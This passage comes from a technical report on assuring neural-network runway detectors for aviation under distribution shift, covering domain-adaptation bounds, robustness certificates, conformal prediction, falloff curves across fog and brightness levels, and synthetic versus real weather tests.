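Total variation considers every event, including many that no network could ever single out. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replace it with a distance tied to the family H of models from which the developers choose. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, for yes/no classifiers and leaving out a term for limited samples,

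E_service ≤ E_development + ½·d_H + λ.

Two models from the family may disagree more often in service than in development, or less often. The *divergence* d_H is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models, doubled by convention. The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of development error and service error that any single model in the family achieves.

The parallel runways example shows the effect of λ. The pictures are the same in development and in service, so the divergence is zero. A model that always picks the left runway has errors of 5% and 80%, which add up to 85%, and one that always picks the right runway has a higher total. So λ is 85%, and the bound is 90%, against a true error of 80%. Without λ, the formula would give 5%. In the example of odd and even points, the divergence is also close to zero and λ is close to 1.

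The company can estimate the divergence without correct answers by training a classifier to distinguish development images from service images. If the best classifier is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of both, the divergence term adds 20 percentage points to the bound. For the term to add no more than 1 in 10,000, the classifier could be right at most 50.005% of the time. Measuring its accuracy that finely would take on the order of a hundred million images, and the company has hardly any service images before approval. The term for limited samples is also a problem because it grows with the VC dimension of the family. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 100,000 images each from development and service, it adds 198 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous.

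Computing the joint error λ requires labelled service data. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither a better proof nor a better algorithm can remove the need for both λ and the divergence to be small. If either may be large, any learning method without labelled service data has, on some tasks, at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more, even under covariate shift.

Recent work tries to replace λ with something measurable. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace the problem to how theorists define a change in the correct answers. The usual definition compares the answers to the same input in both distributions, which makes no sense for inputs that occur in only one of them. Chen and Xia instead use *optimal transport*, which matches the inputs of one distribution to those of the other so that the total distance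 between matched inputs is as small as possible. They use this matching to define both kinds of shift. Their algorithm, DataShifts, estimates the shifts and the bound from samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops the same approach.

This would be useful to an airline that already has labelled images from service. It doesn't help an applicant much before those images exist, because measuring how the correct answers have changed requires correct answers for both the training data and the flight data.

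### Certificates for every nearby distribution

Another approach is to fix a radius around the training distribution and bound the error for every distribution within it. The applicant then only has to show that the service distribution stays within the radius, and does not have to predict it.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the radius by the *Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a development error E and a radius ρ, the error in service is at most

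E + 2C·√(E(1 − E)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2E), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)·√(2 − ρ²).

The bound holds as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √E, where ρ is the Hellinger distance between the development and flight data distributions and E is the error rate on development data. It does not depend on the network's size or structure. If the development error is 1 in 10,000, the bound on the error in flight is about 6 in 10,000 at a distance of 0.01, and about 2.3% at 0.1.

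The certificate covers every type of shift within the radius, including changes in the correct answers, so it is conservative for plain covariate shift. It can still equal the actual error. Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the answer perfectly in the training data, reversed the colours in the test data, and mixed the two sets in varying proportions. A classifier that relies only on colour is wrong on exactly the reversed share of the mixture, and with a development error of zero the formula gives the same share.

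The bounds differ when applied to the two invented shifts. The winter column starts from a measured error of 1.7%, and the fog column from the bound of 1 in 10,000. Both calculations assume that nothing changes within a condition.

| Method | Hazy winter (true error 4.5%) | Fog rises from 0.33% to 10% of approaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 41.7% (distance 0.40) | 9.7% (distance 0.097) |
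| Hellinger certificate | 31% (distance 0.32) | 7.3% (distance 0.19) |
| Average squared density ratio | 22% (average 2.8) | 2.0% (average 3.8) |
| Largest density ratio | 8.5% (ratio 5) | 0.30% (ratio 30) |
| Each condition separately | 4.5% | 0.37% |

The Hellinger certificate is tighter here than the total variation one, but still much looser than the bounds from methods that use the conditions directly. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem.

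The *Wasserstein distance* suits a different kind of shift. It is the average distance by which one would have to move the inputs of one distribution to turn it into the other, by the cheapest route. Suppose that ageing makes every picture from a camera slightly softer. No softened image equals an original, so the total variation distance can be 1 and the density ratio infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is small. If the network's loss can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then

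loss in service ≤ loss in development + L × distance.

For example, if changing an image by one unit moves a predicted runway corner by at most 3 pixels, and softening the images changes them by 0.2 units on average, the average corner error grows by at most 0.6 pixels.

This requires a smooth loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) sets out the usual conditions: bounded inputs, a bounded loss, and a limit such as L on how fast the loss changes. Pixel values are bounded, but a count of missed runways breaks the last condition because it jumps from 0 to 1. L is also hard to find. Weber and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for ordinary networks, meaning that no known method is fast for large ones. In their comparison on small artificial problems, the Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, and one soon became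 vacuous as the shift increased.

More test data would not fix such a certificate. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the gap that depends on the distance, not the number of examples.

Published certificates on realistic image collections are still far from aviation targets. In 2022, Weber and colleagues gave the first useful certificates for ImageNet under shift, for a full-sized network and with 99% confidence. *Escaping Parameter Space* gives values from October 2026 for large pretrained vision models used without further training. Its best certified errors are 1.4% on a ten-class set of small photographs, 12.1% on a similar set with 100 classes, and 23.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

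The paper also computes useful certificates for all eight of its models on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set on which ImageNet models do worse. The gap, apparently between certified and measured error, was about 5.5 points there and 2.2 points on the original. These certificates appear to rely on data from the shifted distribution, since the paper computes them for ImageNet-V2 itself. They cover the paper's stored-example rule, not the network. Even the 1.4% is 140 times the runway company's 1 in 10,000, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

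### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* attaches a margin of error to each output instead of bounding the network's error rate. Suppose the detector draws a box around the runway. The company takes a *calibration set* of examples not used for training and scores each one by how far the true runway extends beyond the box. With 999 examples and a tolerated miss rate α of 10%, it takes the 900th smallest score, say 6 pixels, and enlarges every later box by 6 pixels on each side. The enlarged box will contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time. In general, with n examples, the margin is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

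Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to runway detection in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, and stress that it needs no change to the network's training. The method works for any network and any distribution, provided only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. Independent data from a single distribution satisfy this condition.

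The guarantee is weaker than it looks for low miss rates, because it is an average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule needs at least 9,999 calibration approaches. With that many, it takes the largest score as the margin, and there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 10,000. To reduce this chance to 5%, the company needs 30,000 approaches, as many as the zero-failure rule requires. The method also doesn't limit the size of the margin, so a box that covers half the picture can satisfy it.

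When flight data follow a different distribution from the training data, the two are no longer exchangeable, so a bound that assumes exchangeability may not hold. For example, a 10% miss rate could combine 5% in clear conditions with 55% in haze or at dusk, if haze and dusk made up a tenth of the data. If their share rose to half in winter, the overall miss rate would rise to 30%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for covariate shift by giving each calibration score an importance weight. The new input's weight is assigned to an infinite score, since its true score might exceed every calibration score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the correction with two groups whose frequencies change, much like clear and foggy approaches. With the correction, the guarantee holds in service on average over the new mix.

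In the fog example, each of the 100 foggy approaches has a weight of 30, and all the weights add up to 30,000. A new approach in fog therefore places about 0.1% of the total weight on the infinite score. If the tolerated miss rate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, that share is too large, and the method returns an infinitely large box for every approach in fog. The infinite box is valid, but it shows that 100 foggy approaches are too few for the method to guarantee that miss rate with a finite box.

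The weighted method needs the density ratio, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls knowing this ratio the key assumption. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that developers can learn the ratio from data. It also notes that weighting shrinks the effective calibration set, so the miss rate varies more from one calibration set to another.

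### Using unlabelled data from service

Once the aircraft is flying, the company can collect inputs but usually not the correct answers for them. In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose using these inputs to reshape the original test set. They choose some *neurons* (the network's units) near the network's output and divide each one's possible values into bins. In operation, the system only counts how often each neuron's value falls into each bin, so it need not store images. An optimisation program then removes as few examples as possible from the test set so that the share of examples in every bin is within a tolerance of the share seen in operation. The company measures the network's performance again on the remaining examples.

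One test of the method used handwritten digits, 20 neurons and a tolerance of 0.01. The test set deliberately had too many sevens, eights and nines compared with the 5,300 images that represented operation. The program usually finished in under 15 minutes on a laptop, and in most runs the reshaped test set came closer to the true mix of digits. This suggests that the new performance estimate would also be better, but the method has no proven bound and, according to the paper, still needs to be tried in more complex scenarios.

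The tolerance of 0.01 is a serious limitation for aviation because it is a hundred times the company's failure rate. The method also matches each neuron separately, so combinations of neurons can still differ. Removing data loosens the bound. To raise fog from 0.33% to 10% of the test set by removal alone, the company would have to keep its 100 foggy approaches and only 900 clear ones. With no failures in those 1,000, the zero-failure rule gives a bound of 3 in 1,000, the same as the density ratio. The method would also miss a shift that doesn't affect the chosen neurons, for instance if the network responds to a taxiway as it does to a runway.

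Garg and colleagues estimate the error in service from the network's own confidence. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of development examples below it equals the development error. The predicted error in service is then the share of service examples below the same threshold. On many image and text collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that the method must fail on some shifts, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Both methods could alert an operator to falling performance, but neither supplies an ε that an applicant could use in a safety assessment.

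### What an applicant could establish before service

| Quantity | Could the applicant establish it before service? |
| --- | --- |
| Share of each listed condition in service | Mostly, from weather records and planned routes |
| Failure rate in each condition | Yes, by testing, if each condition gets enough independent approaches |
| Distance or density ratio between whole images | No |
| Joint error λ | No; trial flights with labelled images give a partial answer |
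| Effect of a known change to the camera | Partly, if engineers can measure the change and limit how strongly the network responds |
| Share of service inputs unlike any test input | Not from the test data |

The density ratio by condition is the most practical basis for a bound, because the applicant can largely control it. The applicant decides how many approaches to fly in fog, and the ODD can limit the conditions the airline may meet. Weather records cover many years, so the applicant can base the maximum share of each condition on bad winters rather than average ones. If the authority sets the probability of a condition to 1, the shares no longer matter, and the applicant only has to test that condition thoroughly.

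The weak point is the assumption that, within each condition, approaches flown in service resemble those tested. The 100 foggy approaches might all come from two inland airports on autumn mornings, while the airline meets sea fog at night. Using more categories reduces this problem but leaves fewer test flights in each. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise warn of inputs that lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) but in regions that the training data do not cover properly. They add that a system's environment changes over its lifetime, so evidence gathered before deployment can go out of date.

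An applicant can make this remainder explicit by adding a term η for the share of service approaches that resemble no tested condition:

E_service ≤ Λ·E_development + η.

The formula assumes that the detector fails on all of those approaches. With 37,500 failure-free approaches and Λ = 1.25, the first term is 1 in 10,000. If one service approach in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests, the bound becomes 11 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from η. Further test flights under the same conditions would not lower η. If 3,000 randomly chosen trial flights on the airline's real routes included no unfamiliar approaches, η would be at most about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided that someone can recognise an unfamiliar approach when it occurs.

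## Measuring how performance falls as data move away from the training set

The runway company has so far treated fog as a single condition, but visibility can be 5 kilometres in thin mist and 200 metres in thick fog. If all 100 of its foggy test approaches were in thin mist, the measured failure rate is a poor guide to thick fog. The company can instead test the detector at several fog densities and plot the error against the density, which gives a *falloff curve*. The density at which the curve crosses the tolerable error is the limit of safe use, and the company could write it into the ODD as a minimum visibility.

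### Drawing the curve

The company chooses a change whose severity it can adjust, such as fog density, brightness or blur. It applies the change to its test images at several levels and measures the error at each. The limit is the highest level at which the error is still tolerable. Researchers usually make the changes by computer because this lets them keep everything else in the image the same. They also don't need new labels, because the runway stays in the same place in the image when fog is added.

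Severity should correspond to something the crew or the aircraft can measure. A pilot can act on a visibility limit of 3 kilometres, but not on a setting of 0.05 in a fog-drawing program unless someone has matched that setting to real visibility.

The tolerance should apply to the error itself, not to its growth. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a network trained on computer-generated images to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from photographs. The degradation ratio is the network's error on real photographs divided by its error on generated images. This ratio makes weak networks look good because their error was large to begin with. On one set of real photographs, giving the same answer every time produces an error only 7.3 times the network's error on generated images. If the network's error grew sevenfold on those photographs, it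 would therefore be about as bad as a fixed guess.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) finds a similar problem with networks that predict the paths of road users. Ranking the networks by their performance under shift gives almost the opposite order to ranking them by how little their performance changed.

### Lohn's evidence that performance falls gradually

People often call neural networks *brittle*, meaning that they work well within some bounds and break easily outside them. Lohn disputed both parts of this description in a 2020 study that compared image classifiers with safety standards. The classifiers failed far too often for safety-critical use even within their bounds, and Lohn argued that their performance declines smoothly outside them.

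Lohn took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet and altered them in ten ways, at ten levels each. The alterations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch hiding part of the picture, and many small patches hiding about the same area. Most ranged from slight to severe, though people could still make out the pictures at the most severe level. Two kinds of noise stopped at a milder level because they impaired the networks more than they impair people. Five widely used networks from the mid-2010s then classified all 100,000 altered pictures without retraining.

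Accuracy generally fell smoothly, although the curves had different shapes and Lohn notes that a few of the declines were more sudden. Under one type of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. Many small patches reduced the accuracy of all five networks more than one large patch did. Some networks stayed accurate under changes in brightness and others under noise, and networks of similar design did not always behave alike.

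Lohn also used published error rates for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text network, and for human listeners. The rates are the percentage of words each got wrong.

| Recordings | Network | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6 | 31.3 |

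People and the network both did worse on accented and noisy speech. People still did better than the network, but Lohn regards the two declines as comparable. The comparison is loose because the recordings differ in kind and can't be placed on a single scale of severity. The network's training data may also have included similar accents and noise. For images, Lohn did not test people and relied on an earlier study in which people beat the networks on most alterations.

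These results are now dated, and they concern photographs and speech, not flight. They also can't show whether a network is safe for aviation. On a plot of accuracy from 0% to 100%, a hundredfold rise in the error rate, from 0.01% to 1%, is barely visible. With 1,000 images at each level, even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

### A limit for a simulated car

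In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) argue that a system should rely on its network only up to some threshold of data shift, then stop or hand control to a person, and they try to find that threshold. Their networks steered a simulated car using images from a driving game, and a conventional steering program supplied the correct angles.

Sikar and Garcez added the same number to every pixel value in frames recorded on two simulated circuits, using 241 numbers from −120 to +120. Negative numbers darken the picture and positive ones brighten it. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and they set any result outside that range to the nearer end. The network made 10,360,826 predictions in all. Its steering angles were clearly wrong at +120 and close to becoming so at +80. Sikar and Garcez therefore placed the limit for brightening between +40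 and +80, with about the same limit for darkening, and treated ±40 as the safe range.

They judged this from plots of the steering angle and did not set a tolerance in advance, so someone else could reasonably choose a different cutoff. Because the frames were recorded, the network's steering errors never affected the car's path. In live driving, small errors in one direction can add up until the car leaves the road, or the network may correct them on the next frame. The result is also historical and gives no direct evidence about aircraft, but it clearly illustrates the method.

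### Distances between data sets

A brightness setting is known only when someone has deliberately changed the image. To use their limit on new images, Sikar and Garcez therefore needed another way to measure how far an image had moved from the training data. They counted how often each pixel value occurs in a training frame and in a new frame, then compared the two resulting histograms, P and Q. Other researchers compare *features*, the internal signals a network computes from an image.

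| Distance | How to compute it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Histogram intersection | Σ min(P, Q); 1 means identical | Where the pixels are |
| Bhattacharyya distance | −ln Σ √(P·Q); 0 means identical | Where the pixels are |
| Relative entropy | Σ P·log(P/Q); 0 means identical | Where the pixels are; it also changes if P and Q swap places, and it is infinite if Q is zero where P is not |
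| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of an input's features from the training average, scaled by how much the training features vary | Anything the features ignore |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Difference between the averages and spreads of the features of two image sets | Anything the features ignore; single bad images in a large set |

Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds. One minus the histogram intersection is the total variation distance between the two histograms. Using either number in the bounds for shifted data would be a mistake, because those bounds need distances between distributions of labelled images, and these numbers compare only the pixel values of two images.

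Sikar and Garcez proposed accepting the network's output only if the intersection is above 0.40, the Bhattacharyya distance is at most 0.30, or the relative entropy is below 0.60. They preferred the intersection because it takes the least computation, but its threshold is rough. In their published comparisons of 20 random pairs of frames, it correctly rejects every frame shifted by ±80, but it also rejects 14 of the 40 frames shifted by ±40, which they count as safe. Two unaltered frames can also differ a lot. In one pair the intersection was 0.61 with no shift and 0.71 after brightening by 40, so by this measure the altered frame was closer to the training frame than the original was.

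Shifts of equal distance can also reduce performance by different amounts. If the company turned every runway photograph upside down, all three histogram measures would show no difference, but the detector would probably fail. A runway 10 pixels wide and 50 long takes up 1% of a 224 by 224 image. Covering it would leave the intersection at about 0.99, while brightening the whole image by 40 would lower the intersection far more and might do no harm.

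Feature distances avoid the upside-down problem if the features are sensitive to the change. *SEVI* (2026), on training real robots to work safely, measures the Mahalanobis distance in the features of the network that estimates risk. In one task the average distance was about 1.2 under familiar conditions and above 8.5 after the researchers added distracting objects and changed the cables. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) explains that FID takes its features from a network pretrained on other images. Those features may not capture what matters for runways.

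Even a good feature distance measures only how much the data have changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns networks that make predictions from tables of data, points out that its distance signal is large whenever the inputs shift, whether or not the shift makes the predictions worse. The company therefore has to measure the error at each distance, separately for each kind of change. A distance limit derived from brightness tests, for example, would not apply to fog.

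### Gradual and abrupt losses in newer tests

The amount of testing needed depends on how gradually performance falls. If the curve is smooth, a few levels of shift are enough to locate the limit, but a sudden drop can lie between two levels that both appear safe.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog or an artistic style to images in gradual steps. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 images with 14 kinds of shift, and recorded each image's *failure point*, the lowest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. The answer for a single image always changes abruptly from right to wrong. A falloff curve looks gradual only because different images fail at different severities.

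In tests of image classifiers, the failure points were spread out for snow but bunched together for a cartoon style, where most classifiers failed suddenly at about 1.5 on the severity scale. The classifiers may have mistaken cartoon pictures for comic books, an ImageNet class. For a painting style, one modern network design failed gradually and another failed sharply at 1.5. Networks that did best under a mild painting style could do worst under a strong one, so testing at a single severity could lead a company to choose the wrong network.

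Of the newer tests, the closest to aviation uses ground cameras to detect drones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog to clear images at ten densities. They compared a detector trained on clear images with one of the same design trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a detector misses drones, raises false alarms or draws inaccurate boxes around drones. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

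| Fog setting | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.06 | 0.278 | 0.482 |
| 0.08 | 0.122 | 0.437 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes early, in light to moderate fog, so a test with only clear and very foggy images would miss where the detector fails. They describe the step from clear sky to the lightest fog as the steepest, but that step is five times as wide as the later ones. Per 0.01 of the fog setting, the score falls by about 0.04 between clear sky and 0.05, but by 0.095 between 0.05 and 0.06. They did not test any fog thinner than 0.05. If a user required a score of at least 0.5, the limit for the clear-trained detector would lie somewhere in this untested range.

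The detector trained on clear images scored below 0.2 once the fog setting reached 0.07, while the one trained on foggy images did not fall that low until 0.13. Training on foggy images also lowered the score in clear sky by 9%. When fog hid drones, the detectors mostly missed them altogether, and the remaining boxes were about as well placed as in clear sky. If a runway detector behaved the same way, fog would cause a loss of guidance more often than wrong guidance, which Balduzzi and colleagues consider the more dangerous of the two.

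These results partly support both sides of the brittleness dispute. Snow mostly produced the gradual decline that Lohn described. Fog produced a steep decline in a detector trained without fog, and a much later one in a detector trained with it. Brittleness therefore seems to depend on the kind of shift and the training data as much as on the general properties of neural networks, so a company has to measure it for its own network.

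### Putting confidence on the limit

The limit must also allow for chance. Suppose the company tests the detector at five fog levels, with 3,000 independent images at each, and sets a tolerance of 1%. The upper bounds in the table come from the exact binomial formula.

| Fog level | Failures in 3,000 images | Measured error | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (thinnest) | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
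| 2 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| 4 | 60 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 (thickest) | 400 | 13.3% | 14.4% |

Each level gives the company another chance to be wrong. If the true error were just over 1% at all five levels and the company tested each on separate images, the probability of wrongly passing at least one would be up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows how quickly this probability grows with the number of tests. The company could allow a 1% risk at each level instead of 5%, which keeps the total risk to at most 5% by the union bound but widens every bound.

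Testing in a fixed order makes the correction unnecessary. The company starts with the thinnest fog and moves to the next level only if the upper bound is below 1%. Here the bound is below 1% at levels 1, 2 and 3 but not at level 4, so level 3 is the limit.

Suppose the true error first exceeds 1% at level 4. The company tests level 5 only if it passes level 4, so it can make a false claim only if it wrongly passes level 4. The probability of that is at most 5%, so the probability of any false claim is also at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves the general result. The proof does not require the tests at different levels to be independent, so the company can reuse the same 3,000 scenes, adding more fog at each level.

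Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, showed that researchers can run several tests without correcting for multiple testing if they fix the order of the tests beforehand and stop at the first failure.

The gain can affect whether a level passes. If the detector had failed on 19 images at level 3, the upper bound would be 0.93% with fixed-order testing, which is below the tolerance. With the risk split five ways, the bound would be 1.06%, which is above the tolerance, and the company would have to set the limit at level 2.

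The company has to choose the order of the tests and the tolerance before it sees the results. It must also stop at the first failure, even if that failure was due to chance and the next level would have passed. The joint 95% guarantee covers only the claim that the error is below 1% at each of levels 1 to 3. The tighter bounds in the table hold with 95% confidence individually, but not jointly.

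*Learn then Test* also allows several sequences with separate starting points. The company could run one sequence for fog and one for darkness, each with a 2.5% risk of error, giving it a limit for each condition with 95% confidence overall.

Lohn proposed using such measurements in safety assessments. Certifiers would sort conditions into levels, from in-distribution to very far out of distribution, estimate how often each occurs, and set a required performance for each. Suppose the five fog levels occur on 90%, 7%, 2%, 0.9% and 0.1% of approaches. All five bounds must now hold together, so each is allowed a 1% chance of being wrong, and the bounds become 0.15%, 0.33%, 0.67%, 2.7% and 14.9%. Weighted by how often each level occurs, they average about 0.21%.

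Aviation also usually needs a much tighter tolerance than 1%. At 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 failure-free tests at every fog density. Few companies could fly that many real approaches, which is one reason to use artificial fog.

### Conditions between the tested levels

Tests at fog levels 3 and 4 give no guarantee about the fog between them unless the company assumes something about how error changes with fog density. A straight line between the measured errors, 0.33% and 2.0%, crosses 1% when the density is 40% of the way from level 3 to level 4. The true curve might cross much earlier. In the drone tests, a straight line between the scores in clear sky and the thickest fog predicts a score of 0.18 at a fog setting of 0.10, but the detector trained on clear-sky data scored 0.066.

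A more cautious assumption is that the error never falls as the fog thickens. The bound at level 3 then also covers all thinner fog, and the company makes no claim about thicker fog. The assumption is reasonable for fog, which only removes information, but not for every change. For example, brightening a picture taken at dusk may make the runway easier to see, but further brightening may wash it out.

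The company can avoid assuming a shape for the error curve by choosing each test image's severity at random between levels 2 and 3. The resulting bound covers the average error over that band, but the average can hide a sharp rise in error within it. If all the failures occurred in the foggiest tenth of the band, the error there would be ten times the average.

### Combined and unforeseen changes

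A limit on fog alone assumes that nothing else changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that earlier benchmarks mostly tested one shift at a time, while real data may contain several at once.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks that steer a simulated car, changing up to three of these factors at once: scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Moving from the countryside to a city reduced performance by 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Making both changes reduced it by only 29%. They suggest that city lights at night restore some useful edges in the picture. But changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced performance by 81%, although modest seasonal changes, such as from summer to spring, reduced it by only about 15% on their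 own. Neither adding the separate losses nor taking the larger one would have predicted these results.

The effect of several changes also depended on the network. One trained from scratch completed every run in its training conditions, 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. A network that used image features from a large pretrained model completed 89% after one change, 88% after two and 90% after three. Pretrained features may therefore reduce how much performance falls as changes are added, but the best version of the network that used them was more than a hundred times slower than the one trained from scratch, which could rule it out for use on an aircraft.

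Testing every combination is as impractical here as it was for the ODD. Even four kinds of change with five levels each would need almost 1.9 million images at 3,000 per combination. The company also cannot avoid much of this testing by assuming that results for one type of change apply to another. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests networks that count people in crowds, compared how 253 pairs of image degradations affect different models. Only one pair had a correlation above 0.9, and seven more were between 0.8 and 0.9.

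Some changes in the data cannot be increased step by step. The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes disturbances to single pixels from changes to the objects, the scene or the whole scenario. Brightness and noise are easy to adjust, but there is no obvious scale for the difference between one airport and another. Hodge and colleagues add causes that a test team might not think of, such as a camera mounting that wears out and vibrates, or software that reads a temperature in the wrong unit, and a falloff curve leaves out any change that the team did not think to plot.

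### Simulated and real weather

Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that matter to the network. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. They tested each network on clear pictures altered with 15 kinds of artificial damage and on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

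| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in on average, though not for every type. The exceptions are a serious problem for aviation, because fog and night are among the conditions that a landing aid most needs to handle. Even a high correlation would show only that networks which do well on artificial weather tend to do well on real weather, not that the error rates match, and a limit depends on the error rate.

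Other studies found similar mismatches. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which asks models questions about driving videos, one model beat another under all four kinds of artificial damage but lost to it under every matching real condition. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs, and it did better on their generated weather than on real photographs of the same weather. They suspect that the real photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. Generated weather better isolates the effect of weather, but images taken from an aircraft in real fog will differ in these other ways too, so a limit based on generated images could be too generous.

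One response is to match the artificial weather to measurements of real weather. *CrowdCC* chose its rain and snow settings so that certain statistics of the altered pictures fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real ones. It acknowledges that this checks only how the pictures look, not whether the results carry over. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), which tests systems that map their surroundings with a single camera, instead checks whether artificial and real conditions cause the same kinds of failure and produce the same ranking of methods, without expecting the errors to be equal. This is sensible for choosing between methods, but it does not give a company its limit.

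Real flights could at least expose a badly wrong curve. If each of the company's 100 foggy approaches provided one image at fog level 3 and the detector made no errors on them, the true error at that level would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, which is too loose a bound to confirm a 1% tolerance. But if the detector failed on 10 of the images, the company would know that its artificial fog was too easy.

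### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have also tried to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled images from service, which would place those images on the falloff curve. *ALSA* (2025) divides the methods into those that use the probabilities a network gives to its answers, such as the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues, and those that use the similarity between the new data and the training data. *ALSA* uses the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, because the conversion discards information, and reports better estimates on image, text and graph data.

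*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most of these methods are weak because they rely entirely on the network being assessed, whose outputs may be biased by a shift. It proposes also consulting a large general-purpose model. This could help if the general model recognises runways in conditions missing from the detector's training data, but the company would then need evidence that the general model is reliable in those conditions.

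*When to Trust a PFN* combines a distance with the drop in the network's average confidence, which indicates whether the shift is harming performance. It proves that the drop tracks the loss of accuracy if, among other conditions, the new data are a mixture of familiar data and data very far from them, and the network's confidence in its default answer matches how often that answer is right. Checking this match requires labels from the new conditions. The check matters because the network in the spacecraft study could give a badly wrong position with a narrow margin of error. That study concludes that developers have to validate a network's stated uncertainty under the shift itself.

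*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that no method can estimate a yes/no classifier's error without a minimum number of labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones are available. For a modest tolerance, that number need not be large. If the company labelled 300 independent images chosen at random from the airline's first hazy winter and the detector made no errors on them, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the detector's error rate that winter was below 1%.

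## Measured results for landing, taxiing and traffic detection

Few published tests of aviation networks plot a falloff curve. Most compare a network's scores on two or three image sets, such as computer-generated and real images. For runway detectors the usual score is *average precision* (AP). A detector draws boxes on the image and gives each one a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. Accepting lower-confidence boxes finds more runways but also adds more false boxes. AP averages the share of correct boxes over this trade-off, so 1 is perfect. Most of the scores below also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely drawn boxes. An AP of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 40% of runways, and no formula converts AP into the failure rate that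 a safety assessment needs.

### Synthetic and real runways

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced the data set that much of the public research uses. Its training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, all generated from Google Earth. Its test set has 2,221 generated images of 79 runways at airports not seen in training, and 103 frames from videos of real landings. People marked the runway corners in the real frames by hand. The generated images show clear daylight and a fully visible runway at most 3 nautical miles away. The real frames include ordinary ("nominal") and difficult ("edge") cases.

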